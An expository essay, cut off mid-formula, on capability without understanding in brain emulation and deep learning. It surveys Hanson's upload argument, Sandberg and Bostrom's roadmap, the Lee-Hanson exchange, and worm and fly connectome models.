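# Capability without understanding in brain emulation and deep learning

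## What it means to build a mind without understanding it

Engineers sometimes build a system that does intelligent work without being able to explain how its structure produces that work. Two technologies make this relevant to artificial minds. Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into software, though nobody has yet done this for a human. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models and image recognizers, trains large networks of simple artificial neurons by automatically adjusting their internal numbers to reduce errors.

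The economist Robin Hanson proposed in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that people might learn to copy brains before they learned to design intelligence from scratch. Anders Sandberg described the aim in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (2013) as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". Deep learning has produced capable systems by a different method, but its engineers also lack an understanding of how their systems work. Lillicrap and Kording admitted in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how a trained network does its processing.

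This section is about whether the builders of a mind understand it. Philosophers also dispute whether a language model itself understands the text it handles, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contributes to that dispute. Neither answer would settle whether the builders understand how the model works. The designers of a pocket calculator can explain every step it takes, though it presumably understands nothing, whereas a ten-year-old understands a good deal and her parents cannot explain how her neurons do it.

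### Three kinds of understanding

Ordinary software is one example. Programmers write source code, which people can read, with names and comments that show what each part is for. A compiler translates it into machine code, a long series of elementary instructions for a processor, such as fetching a number, adding two numbers, or jumping to a given line if the result is zero. The processor needs only the machine code to run the program. Suppose a company has run its payroll on a compiled program for twenty years, but the source code disappeared long ago and nobody now at the company ever read it.

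The company's technician has the processor's manual. She knows exactly what each instruction does to the memory and which instruction follows. This is component understanding: knowing how the small parts of a system change state and affect each other. It is enough to keep the program going. When the old machine fails, she can write software for a new one that carries out every old instruction faithfully, and the payroll will run as before, though she still has no idea how it works out overtime. (Hanson's case for copying brains rests on the same possibility.)

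Functional understanding is knowing why a system's parts, arranged as they are, produce its abilities and aims. Someone who understood the payroll program this way could point to the code that handles overtime and explain why it gives the right sum. They could also say what the program would do if an employee's tax status changed in the middle of a month, even if that had never happened.

The clerks have never seen an instruction or a line of source code. They know from weekly use that the program rounds down, that the December run takes longer and that hyphenated surnames cause trouble. On most working days this knowledge is more useful than the technician's manual. It is behavioral familiarity, the ability to predict a system from long experience of how it and similar systems behave, without knowing how it works.

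Suppose the calendar reaches a year that the original programmers did not provide for, because they stored years as two digits. The clerks' twenty years of experience doesn't cover it. The technician can run a copy with the date set forward and watch what happens, but only if she thinks to try that date. Someone who understood the date routine would see the fault on reading it, without having to guess which conditions to test.

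In *Whole Brain Emulation*, their roadmap for the field, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) treated functional understanding of a brain as logically separate from detailed knowledge of how its parts connect and respond. They thought researchers could learn everything about the components and their interactions and still have no insight into how these produce intelligence.

Something similar has been done with a microprocessor. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studies the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors. A simulation built from that wiring could boot Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and it showed the state of every transistor.

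Jonas and Kording then studied the simulated chip as neuroscientists study a brain. They disabled transistors one at a time and checked which games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing some of the rest stopped only one game. The transistors in this last group belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, so it would be wrong to conclude that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong. Several other standard methods gave results that looked strikingly like brain data but fell far short of the textbook account of registers, instruction decoder and arithmetic unit.

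The test was limited because the games were only booted, not played, and most of the methods were classic ones. But every component and the right answer were already known, and the methods still failed to find that answer. Knowing a system's parts well enough to run it may not be enough to understand how it works.

### Copying a brain and training a network

In Sandberg and Bostrom's account, researchers would make an emulation by scanning a brain in fine detail, interpreting the scan as a list of parts with their properties and connections, and running a software model of the whole brain. The model must be faithful enough to behave essentially as the original brain would.

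Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish this from mere simulation. Write *x*(*t*) for the state of the brain at time *t*, *I* for its inputs and *O*(*t*) for its outputs. One rule, *f*, carries each state into the next, and another, *g*, reads off the behavior:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A simulation reproduces the original's outputs within some tolerance, by any means. An emulation must also have the same rule *f*, up to a relabeling of the states. Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, Sandberg and Bostrom in practice require only behavior within the range expected of the original under the same noise. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well.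 But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation would recover the memory or report that there was none.

A neural network, for its part, is a long calculation. Each artificial neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule to the sum (often just replacing a negative result with zero) and passes the result on. At the start the weights are random and the output is worthless. Training supplies examples with known answers, such as labeled photographs, or passages of text in which the network must predict the next word. A loss function turns the gap between the output and the right answer into a single number, the error *L*. Calculus then gives a slope for every weight *w*, namely how fast the error would rise if that weight rose slightly.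 The procedure called gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way:

*w*(new) = *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. If the slope is 0.2 and *η* is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.02. The computer updates all the weights together this way, on batch after batch of examples, until the error is barely falling.

Engineers never pick the value of a neural network's weights or decide what a given neuron is for. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network able to learn to recognize objects, while the knowledge of what a cat looks like ends up in millions of weights. They understand the code well enough to teach it to students, but they lack an account of how the trained network works.

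### Where the ignorance lies

Anyone with a trained network's file can read every weight and repeat any computation exactly, but the network's function remains obscure. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) pointed out that researchers have an artificial network's full wiring, the behavior of each unit, the learning rule and the complete training history, and still have to ask what it would mean to understand the network.

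Lillicrap and Kording suspect that some of this lack of understanding is permanent, because some systems may not compress into rules short enough for a person to hold in mind. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody has found a comparably short way to judge a position in Go. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, are hard to compress below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions are unreadable. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that this is because the world is full of detail that no formula will generate. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song mentions them. A system that knows about balloons has to store all of this.

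I would put less weight on the balloons than Lillicrap and Kording do. The machinery that uses a store of facts may compress even if the facts don't, just as one can understand how a library works without having read the books. The machinery and the system's aims probably matter more than the facts for predicting its behavior. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the optimistic view that intelligence is intelligible in principle, though nobody understands it today, and says that claims of ineffability have a very poor record in science. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that a useful description of trained networks may turn up one day. Interpretability research tries to find one by examining networks' internal workings to explain their behavior.

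For brains, even identifying which parts matter is difficult. The chip that Jonas and Kording studied has one type of transistor with three terminals, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and a similar diversity of proteins at each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. At the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, participants in an informal poll roughly agreed that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside compartments of cells. A couple of participants suspected that it would need even finer detail. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still considered the question unresolved, including how much it matters to model glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) or the chemicals that modulate whole circuits. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*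 lists the components a brain model requires and reports that no existing model contains all of them.

So the builder of an emulation would have to acquire the understanding of components that a network engineer has from the start. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation also needs some functional understanding, to recognize which data are relevant and to test whether the result is working, so "without understanding" in their case means without very much of it.

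People are already familiar with the behavior that human brains produce. Everyone has spent a lifetime predicting other people, largely by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and can also draw on several thousand years of written records. That experience would apply to a working emulation, at least while its circumstances resembled a human life. People have far less experience to apply to a newly trained network. They have used capable language models for only a few years, and each new model may differ from the last in ways that nobody chose.

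In *Epistemic Opacity*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Cape Town, Schoeman (2024) argues that we are starting to struggle to understand modern networks much as we struggle to understand brains. The comparison seems right for functional understanding, but the two cases are nearly opposite when it comes to parts and behavior.

### Two inferences from ignorance

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky conducted a long debate in blog posts about how machine intelligence would arrive. Two lines of reasoning in and around that debate start from the builders' lack of functional understanding and end in quite different places. Inference (a) concerns the pace of progress and who shares in it:

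1. Nobody has a functional understanding of intelligence.
2. If nobody has it, no single insight can give one project a great lead.
3. If no single insight can do that, progress comes in small steps spread over many projects.
4. Therefore progress is gradual and widely distributed.

Inference (b) concerns the conduct of a particular system:

1. Nobody has a functional understanding of this system.
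2. Without functional understanding of a system, nobody can know in advance what it will do in conditions unlike those in which people have observed it.
3. Therefore nobody can know in advance what this system will do in new conditions.

Both arguments are valid, so any doubt must be about their premises. One objection to the second premise of (a) is that a team may stumble on a method that works far better than its rivals' without knowing why. The third premise overlooks leads that come from money, data or computing power rather than insight. It also equates "gradual" with "widely shared", though a whole industry could advance suddenly together. Hanson himself predicted in a 1994 paper that brain copies made with little understanding could bring "a sharp transition". His usual argument for steady growth, as quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, is that past growth has been steady because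 innovations are typically tiny compared to the world economy. That could be true even if everyone understood intelligence perfectly, so the argument doesn't depend on ignorance.

The weak point of (b) is its second premise. The payroll technician could learn about a new condition by trying it on a copy, and familiarity with people carries over fairly well to situations no one has met before. Physicists likewise predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording reply that atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. I think (b) depends mainly on how far trials and familiarity can replace functional understanding, and logic will not settle that. Going from "nobody can know" to "this is dangerous" is a further step. *MIRI's Approach*, a strategy statement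 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, takes that step explicitly, stating that it is dangerous to create a powerful AI system without understanding why it works.

Neither inference supports or undermines the other. Their first premises differ, since one is about intelligence in general and the other is about a single artifact. Researchers could have an excellent general theory of learning and still be unable to tell what a particular network had learned.

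Either conclusion can also be true without the other. One laboratory might find a new learning rule, a few lines long, that puts it years ahead of everyone else, while the networks it trains remain as unreadable as ever. Progress would then be sudden and concentrated, and nobody could say in advance how the product would behave, so the conclusion of (a) would be false and that of (b) true. Alternatively, hundreds of firms might improve intelligent machines by small steps and document every module as thoroughly as the 6502's registers and adders. Progress would then be gradual and shared, and engineers could work out from the design what a machine would do in new conditions.

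The remaining combinations are also possible. Many laboratories could make small improvements to systems that none of them understand, or one team could pull far ahead because it has a theory that also lets it predict how its systems will behave. A long record of gradual progress is therefore no evidence that the systems are predictable, nor is unforeseen behavior evidence that one project is about to pull far ahead.

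Slow and widely shared progress may still help people become familiar with how these systems behave, because it gives more people more time to watch each generation. Whether that familiarity grows fast enough depends on how much one generation resembles the next.

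## Hanson's plan to copy brains

Hanson based *If Uploads Come First* on the guess that brain copying might arrive before designed intelligence. Most of the paper describes the wages, loans and politics of a world full of "uploads", his word at the time for working software copies of human brains. The rest of the paper depends on his argument that people could copy a mind without understanding it, which takes up only a page or so.

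### Why copying might come first

Hanson began by saying that the brain is one of the most complex systems known, and that designing intelligence, the alternative to copying brains, might be among the hardest tasks engineers ever attempt. He offered this as an impression from nine years of AI research and admitted that many AI researchers disagreed.

Hanson expected computers to match the brain's raw power well before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence, because programmers keep finding better uses for a machine long after it is built. He wrote that by 1994 people could do much more with a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners could. He suspected that existing hardware could run a slow artificial contract lawyer, if anyone had known how to write one.

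The next step only requires neuroscientists to understand how small parts of the brain behave. Researchers would divide the brain into units, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells, each with a limited number of internal states and ways to affect its neighbors. They would need a "good enough" model of how a unit's state changes when its neighbors act on it. Hanson thought such a model should exist because ordinary physics is finite and local, and because brain states survive small disturbances, though he allowed that it might be hard to find. Technicians would then take a real brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and simulate all the units together on a computer. If the unit models are good enough, the simulation should respond to inputs much as the original brain did.

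Hanson compared this to porting a program, which means moving it to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port a program "without understanding it, if one understands the language it was written in". The technician with the payroll program was in this position, and she had the processor's manual to work from. Nobody has written such a manual for the brain, and most of the work in Hanson's plan would go into writing one.

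Hanson expected early versions to go wrong. A model that missed an important detail, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

Hanson (2016) expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*. By then he was calling the copies "ems", short for brain emulations. The plan needs three technologies: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and models of how each type of brain cell processes signals. None was ready, but he thought all three probably would be within about a century. The science journalist John Horgan asked him, for *When Simulations Replace Reality*, how engineers could emulate something that scientists can't explain. Hanson answered that explanation comes in degrees. He said engineers would have to understand how each cell type handles signals, but not why the arrangement works at higher levels.

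Hanson had also become more specific about why he expected ems to come first. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he described asking AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far their field had moved toward human-level ability in that time. They typically told him 5 to 10 percent of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At a constant rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. In the book, he therefore assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrive.

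This part of the argument has aged worst. Deep learning moved much faster than those researchers' answers implied, while nobody has emulated a human brain. A more recent assessment, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. However, Hanson told Horgan only that a scenario deserved a book if it had at least a one percent chance of happening. The porting argument could also still be sound even if emulation doesn't come first, because whether people can copy a brain without understanding it doesn't depend on the order.

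### How much understanding a copy needs

The 2008 roadmap turned Hanson's page into a research program. Under the heading "Little need for whole-system understanding", Sandberg and Bostrom described as "an important hypothesis" the idea that an emulation needs only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules that carry it from one moment to the next. In their example, some neuroscientists think the brain binds the parts of a concept through coordinated oscillations. If that is right, and if the oscillations arise from the properties of neurons and their networks, then a correct model of those properties will oscillate too, even if the modelers don't know the theory.

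In the same section of the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom concede that brain emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". A team that slices up a brain must choose beforehand what to stain and measure, and it can't go back to that brain if it leaves out a molecule that turns out to be important. Their claim is still strong, though weaker than the porting comparison suggests. They expected a successful project to have a broad grasp of many low-level phenomena and to remain far short of understanding thought.

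Sandberg and Bostrom also noticed that computing power can replace some of the understanding. They listed possible levels of detail for an emulation, from whole functional modules at the top, through networks of neurons and the chemistry inside cells, to quantum interactions at the bottom. To replace a brain region with a module, modelers must know what the region computes, which nobody knows for most regions. To emulate quantum interactions, they need mainly basic physics, which is well understood, but also an enormous computer and a huge quantity of simple data. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore thought the first emulations might use finer detail than later ones, because the first builders would not yet know what they could safely leave out.

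A project can make up for only so much ignorance in this way. Sandberg (2014) estimated in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it requires more than about 10²⁷ million instructions per second, roughly the amount needed to track the brain's proteins.

### Why delay would make the change sharper

The 1994 paper predicts a "sharp transition". If no other machine can do a person's work, a working upload is worth a lot of money, and investors will pay for as many as they can employ. A copy needs no childhood or schooling, so the supply of workers could grow as fast as factories could build hardware to run them. In his talk on the book, Hanson said the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, could plausibly double every month.

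He also thought postponing the change would make it more abrupt, so he advised developing uploads quickly. If governments banned uploading for twenty years, computers would keep improving, and the first uploads after the ban would be cheaper to copy and would run faster. Hanson worried that copies of the first few dozen people might then fill almost every job, and that a sudden change would carry more risk of war and social disorder. He thought a delay in nanotechnology, by contrast, would probably soften the transition because ordinary manufacturing would have time to catch up.

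Futurists now call the underlying mechanism a hardware overhang, meaning a stock of cheap computing power that is already available when the last missing piece of a technology arrives. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, explained how this applies to AI, summarizing a talk he had given with Carl Shulman. If computing power is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as researchers can afford a big enough machine. It will use nearly all of that machine, and its makers will have to wait for better hardware before they can run many more. If software is the bottleneck, computers will already be more powerful than such an AI needs by the time somebody works out how to write it. Its makers can then immediately run thousands of copies, or a much faster version. An early transition should therefore be fairly gentle and a late one abrupt. Sandberg thought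 it hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth.

He added that the same applies to brain emulation if neuroscience is the piece that comes last. His 2014 model makes this easy to see. Emulation becomes possible when the slowest of the three technologies is ready:

*T* = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience))

Sandberg measured the overhang as the number of emulations that a million dollars' worth of computing can run at time *T*. Suppose that sum first buys enough computing for one emulation in year *T*₀, and that computing per dollar doubles every *d* years. The number at arrival is then

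*N* = 2^((*T* − *T*₀)/*d*)

If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, then after a twenty-year wait a million dollars would pay for 1,024 emulations on the first day instead of one.

Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios with randomly chosen requirements, budgets and dates. Hardware was the last technology to be ready in 56 percent of them, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Where hardware came last, a million dollars bought at most one emulation at the start. In the other scenarios it most often bought fewer than a thousand, but sometimes billions. Sandberg warned readers to treat the results with great caution because the inputs were largely his own guesses. When he used a different set of historical computer prices, hardware came last in only 32 percent of scenarios and neuroscience in 51 percent. The percentages are therefore very unreliable, but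 the overhang would depend on which technology comes last even if they were wrong.

*The Age of Em* reaches a similar conclusion. If computers are the last technology to mature, Hanson expects people to see the transition coming and many to take part in it. If scanning is last, he expects people to see it coming but fewer to take part. If cell models are last, he expects the transition to surprise people and fewer to take part. He therefore recommends speeding up research on cell models.

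Before the claim that nobody understands intelligence became an argument for gradual change, Hanson used it in 1994 to argue that computers would mature long before anyone could write intelligent software for them, which is the condition for a hardware overhang. One of his posts in the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, collected in a volume under both their names, is titled "Emulations Go Foom", where "foom" is slang for a very fast rise in capability. In his account, the transition is abrupt because a project waiting for cell models lacks component understanding. A lack of functional understanding would not delay the project, even if it were permanent.

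Although change in this scenario is sudden, Hanson imagines many firms and cities competing to employ ems rather than one project taking over. He also thinks that AI software, when it finally arrives, is "quite unlikely to explode in one small place". But he expects extreme concentration in who gets copied, with most wages going to copies of about a thousand people.

### Human motives and shared institutions

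Hanson expected ems to want what people want, again because nobody would understand them. In his talk he assumed that emulations are "opaque", meaning that their owners can switch them on or off, copy them, erase them and change their speed, but don't know how to edit what is inside. (The book allows a limited set of small tweaks.) Ems would therefore inherit all human desires, including those that no longer serve any purpose, and employers couldn't remove their consciences.

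This matters for the argument that we can't predict the behavior of systems we don't understand. If familiarity with human behavior can ever substitute for understanding how the brain works, it should do so for ems.

Hanson's own economic analysis is less reassuring. An upload willing to make copies of itself at low wages will soon have more copies than one who refuses, and the copies inherit its values almost perfectly. Lenders would look for the "few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay. Somebody might also try drugs or torture on a copy, observe the effects, and start again from the same saved state. Hanson didn't advocate such experiments and suspected that ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary. None of these methods requires understanding how the brain works, just as farmers changed the temperament of dogs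 and cattle for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

In particular, he expected attitudes to death to change. Most people today would be horrified to learn that they were a temporary copy due to be deleted this evening. Successful ems might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting what happened at a party. So most ems would come from the edges of the human range and live in conditions no human has experienced. Knowing ordinary people would still help predict how ems behave, though perhaps less than the phrase "human motives" suggests.

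Hanson relied on social ties and shared institutions, rather than kind motives, to keep the peace between uploads and ordinary people. He argued that short people don't band together and kill all the tall people partly because they know another group, such as blond people, might be next, and partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighboring nations or masters and slaves. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people and to borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He thought it unwise to banish them to space, tax them especially heavily or treat them as property. In the later talk he argued similarly that workers could kill retirees and take their savings, but that doing so would threaten institutions the workers also need.

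A footnote in the 1994 paper applies this reasoning to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. The argument depends on shared interests, so it would also work for minds that were not human. But it requires the weaker group to remain worth protecting. Retirees live at the same speed as the people who might rob them, and most workers expect to retire. Humans in the age of em would think perhaps a thousand times slower than a typical em, hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth, and belong to a group that no em will ever join. Hanson answers that the em era might last only a year or two in human time, and that people should worry more about not knowing what follows it. If the era is that short, whatever safety the institutions provide would not last long either. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg still thought that emulation had an advantage over AI in docility, an idea that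 others developed into a safety strategy.

### Can anyone emulate a thing that nobody designed?

In January 2011 the technology writer Timothy B. Lee heard Hanson explain the plan on a podcast and decided that it wasn't remotely plausible. In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, Lee first objected to Hanson's use of the word "port". Programmers who port software modify it, which requires understanding it in some detail. Hanson meant emulation, in which one machine imitates another so closely that the old software runs unchanged. Lee was probably right about the usage, but a better word would not have answered his main objection to the plan.

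Lee argued that emulators work because people designed the machines they imitate. The designers wrote a specification, which a programmer can use to see exactly which details matter. An emulator for an old games console can ignore the voltages in the wires, since the specification covers only ones and zeros. Nobody designed the brain, so it has no specification. A modeler has to guess what to leave out, and the guesses will never be perfect. Small errors in the model of each nerve cell will then grow, as they do in weather forecasts. Lee concluded that computers can only simulate natural systems, not emulate them as they do other computers.

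Several of Lee's readers saw a problem with his weather example. A forecaster needs to predict whether it will rain in a particular place on a particular day, but someone who hires an em as a lawyer only needs it to be competent, even if it doesn't make every choice the original would have made. One reader pointed out that weather models produce a realistic climate even though they can't forecast a particular day a few weeks ahead. Sandberg and Bostrom had set a similar standard for emulations, which need only behave within the range expected of the original. Lee later accepted that readers had largely good reasons for disliking the example, but this didn't settle his question about how anyone would know which details to keep without a specification.

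Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Signal Mappers Decouple*. He wrote that the brain has no human designer, but evolution has shaped it for millions of years to process signals. A signal processor is a physical system that maintains a particular relation between its inputs and outputs. It also has a vast number of other physical properties, such as the temperature of each part and the exact position of every molecule. If these kept interfering with the signals, the device would be useless, so whatever shapes a signal processor must separate, or "decouple", the signals from nearly everything else. Unlike the weather, the brain has been shaped in this way, so a modeler needs to find only the properties that carry signals and the way each part turns inputs into outputs. These should be a tiny fraction of the whole.

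Hanson cited as evidence that 200,000 people already had artificial ears and that brains keep working after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of drugs. An em as capable as a person on mild drugs would be good enough for most jobs.

Artificial ears are a poor example. Lee's *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* pointed out that nobody made them by scanning a natural ear and copying its parts. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, and they used that knowledge to build a new device. They relied on functional understanding, which Hanson's plan was supposed to do without.

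The knock on the head is not a much better comparison, because it disturbs the brain briefly and haphazardly, whereas an error in the model of a cell type would affect every cell of that type all the time. A drug is a closer comparison because it too acts on a whole class of synapses at once. But drugs support both sides of the argument, since people can work after a glass of wine but not under a general anesthetic. A modeler would need to know in advance which of the two a given error resembled.

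A 2012 post on Econlib, an economics site, also criticized the theory itself, calling Hanson's "standard theories" of minds as signal processors only "eccentric tautologies". The complaint has some force. If every system with inputs and outputs counts as a signal processor, it doesn't follow that all of them decouple. If the term covers only systems that decouple, it is still in dispute whether the brain is a signal processor.

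A commenter on Overcoming Bias offered a counterexample. Adrian Thompson had used artificial evolution to produce circuits on a chip that software can rewire. The circuits worked, but they had no clean digital layer and relied on stray electrical effects that a human engineer would have tried to suppress. So evolution does not always decouple. But brains had to keep working through fevers, injuries and bad food, which should have favored sturdier arrangements than a laboratory experiment would. This makes Hanson's view of the brain plausible but does not prove it.

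Lee also argued that a system's parts can be well known and the whole still impossible to compute. His example was proteins, whose chains of amino acids fold into complicated shapes. Biologists knew the chemistry, yet he thought computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within his readers' lifetimes. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a trained neural network, predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. But AlphaFold predicts the final shape without simulating each step of the folding, so it doesn't show that step-by-step simulation, which an emulation would require, takes little computing power. The computing power needed is a fair worry, and in a fifth of Sandberg's scenarios computers never became powerful enough.

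Hanson ended the exchange by saying that engineers need "decent models of each cell type as a signal processor" and no understanding beyond that. He said neuroscientists already had pretty good models of some types and would have to develop them for the rest. By this point the two men agreed on more than it seemed. Lee wanted someone to identify which details of a cell matter, and a decent signal-processing model specifies them. They disagreed about whether such models exist for every cell type and whether researchers can find them.

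Sandberg and Bostrom had already called this the question of scale separation. A system has scale separation when its large-scale behavior does not depend on the details of what happens at much smaller scales. Physicists can predict how a laser beam grows and fades without tracking individual atoms, but to predict a turbulent fluid they must simulate everything down to the smallest eddy. If the brain resembles the laser, modelers can ignore details below some level. Hanson's theory gives a reason to expect such a level but doesn't specify where it lies, and he admitted that nobody knew how many signal-carrying properties a brain has. The roadmap's evidence for scale separation is also mixed, since experimenters have influenced a sensory decision by stimulating a single neuron.

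Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no such level. They thought the best way to find out was to try. If researchers map a nervous system accurately and build a model from the map, any serious mistake in the assumptions should show up as a difference between the model and the animal.

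## Attempts to copy worm, fly and mouse brains

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimeter long, was the obvious animal to start with. The usual laboratory form, a hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons. In 1986 biologists published its connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Forty years later, nobody has built a model that does everything the worm does.

### The worm

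John White and his colleagues took fifteen years to make the 1986 map. They photographed thin slices of worm under an electron microscope and traced each neuron from print to print with colored pens, because their computer had too little memory (64 kilobytes) to do the job. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the map has about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are pores that let current pass directly between cells. The slices came from five animals, including a larva and a male, so no single worm had exactly this wiring. Biologists who later mapped individual worms found that two of the same age can differ in 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections. Both worms still crawl and feed, so many of these differences are presumably harmless, but nobody knows which ones.

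OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began around 2011, tried to simulate the whole animal, from the channels that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane up to the moving body. The project had a map of the connections between the worm's neurons, but biologists had measured the electrical behavior of only a few of its channels, so the modelers used values from other species. Signals in the model run from the neurons to the body but not back. The simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet follow a chemical trail, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn, all of which real worms do.

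A 2024 model called BAAIWorm gets further. It connects 136 detailed neurons to a body with 96 muscles, places the body in a simulated fluid and feeds sensory signals back to the neurons. The virtual worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical much as a real one does. But its builders could check only five of the model neurons against direct electrical recordings, and they set the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They also lacked measured strengths for the synapses, so instead of copying them, they used an optimization program to choose values that made the network's activity resemble recordings.

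The worm may be a misleading test of brain emulation. Critics often argue that if nobody can copy its 302 neurons, there is little hope of copying the 86 billion in a human brain. But in a 2014 interview with MIRI, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, who proposed the term "whole brain emulation", said the worm's neurons don't fire all-or-nothing spikes as ours do. (Zanichelli and colleagues report that a few of them do.) He added that each neuron does so much that the worm is like a collection of 302 brain regions. He thought the fruit fly was a better animal to study. The worm is also hard to record from because it moves constantly. Asimov Press reports that its head can swing nearly twice its own width in a second, and that the best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons.

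These excuses are reasonable, but they imply that researchers still don't have the good models of the parts that Hanson's plan depends on, even for the best-mapped animal in biology.

### What a wiring map leaves out

An electron microscope shows where one neuron meets another. A modeler also needs to know how strongly a signal affects the receiving cell, and whether it excites or inhibits that cell. That depends on which chemical the first neuron releases and which receptors the second one has, and the images reveal little about either. The number of synapses between two neurons gives a rough idea of the connection's strength. The images also don't show how a cell responds to its inputs over time. Two neurons with identical connections may behave differently because their membranes contain different ion channels.

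Some signals bypass the wiring. Neurons release small protein fragments called neuropeptides, which drift to other cells and change those cells' behavior for seconds to hours. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of them. In 2023 a team led by Francesco Randi activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring map did not predict, because of chemical signaling outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues note that no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

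A connectome is therefore like a printout of the payroll program's machine code without the processor's manual.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through images of the brain, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. That came to 19 minutes per neuron, compared with 11 hours in a pilot study six years earlier.

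Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned this map into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. Every neuron in it follows the same simple rule. Incoming signals push its voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back toward a resting level, and if it crosses a threshold the neuron fires a spike and starts again. The influence of neuron *i* on neuron *j* is

*w*(*i*, *j*) = *s*(*i*) · *n*(*i*, *j*) · *W*

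where *n* is the number of synapses from *i* to *j* on the map, and *s* is +1 if neuron *i* excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. The signs came from another group, whose software had learned to guess a neuron's chemical from the look of its synapses. *W*, the strength of a single synapse, is the same throughout the brain, and it was the only number Shiu's team had to fit. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the feeding tube fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

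They then switched on other taste neurons in the model, and touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, to see which cells responded. They also silenced cells to find out which ones the response depended on. Finally, they compared the results with recordings from real flies and with experiments that silenced or activated the same neurons in living flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 percent were right. The simulations also suggested a new role for a class of taste neurons called Ir94e in inhibiting feeding.

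This is the best evidence so far for Hanson's premise. The team put no theory of feeding into the model, and its neurons are cruder than any neuroscientist believes real ones to be, yet the wiring and the signs were enough to identify most of the cells that matter. But the success is narrow. Feeding and antennal grooming were already well-studied circuits, and the team had tuned *W* on one of them. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also leaves out gap junctions and treats dopamine and serotonin, which can change the state of whole circuits, as ordinary excitatory signals. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, say nobody has yet simulated a fly brain in which every neuron is active at its normal resting level.

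### Finding missing numbers by training

Another group, led by Janne Lappalainen, used the wiring of the fly's visual system in a different way. The neurons behind a fly's eye form repeating columns, so the team could map a small region in detail and extend the pattern to about 45,000 neurons in 721 columns. They used 64 types of cell and inferred the signs of their connections from the genes the cells express. They did not assume that all synapses were equally strong:

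*w*(*i*, *j*) = *s*(*i*, *j*) · *n*(*i*, *j*) · *α*(*A*, *B*)

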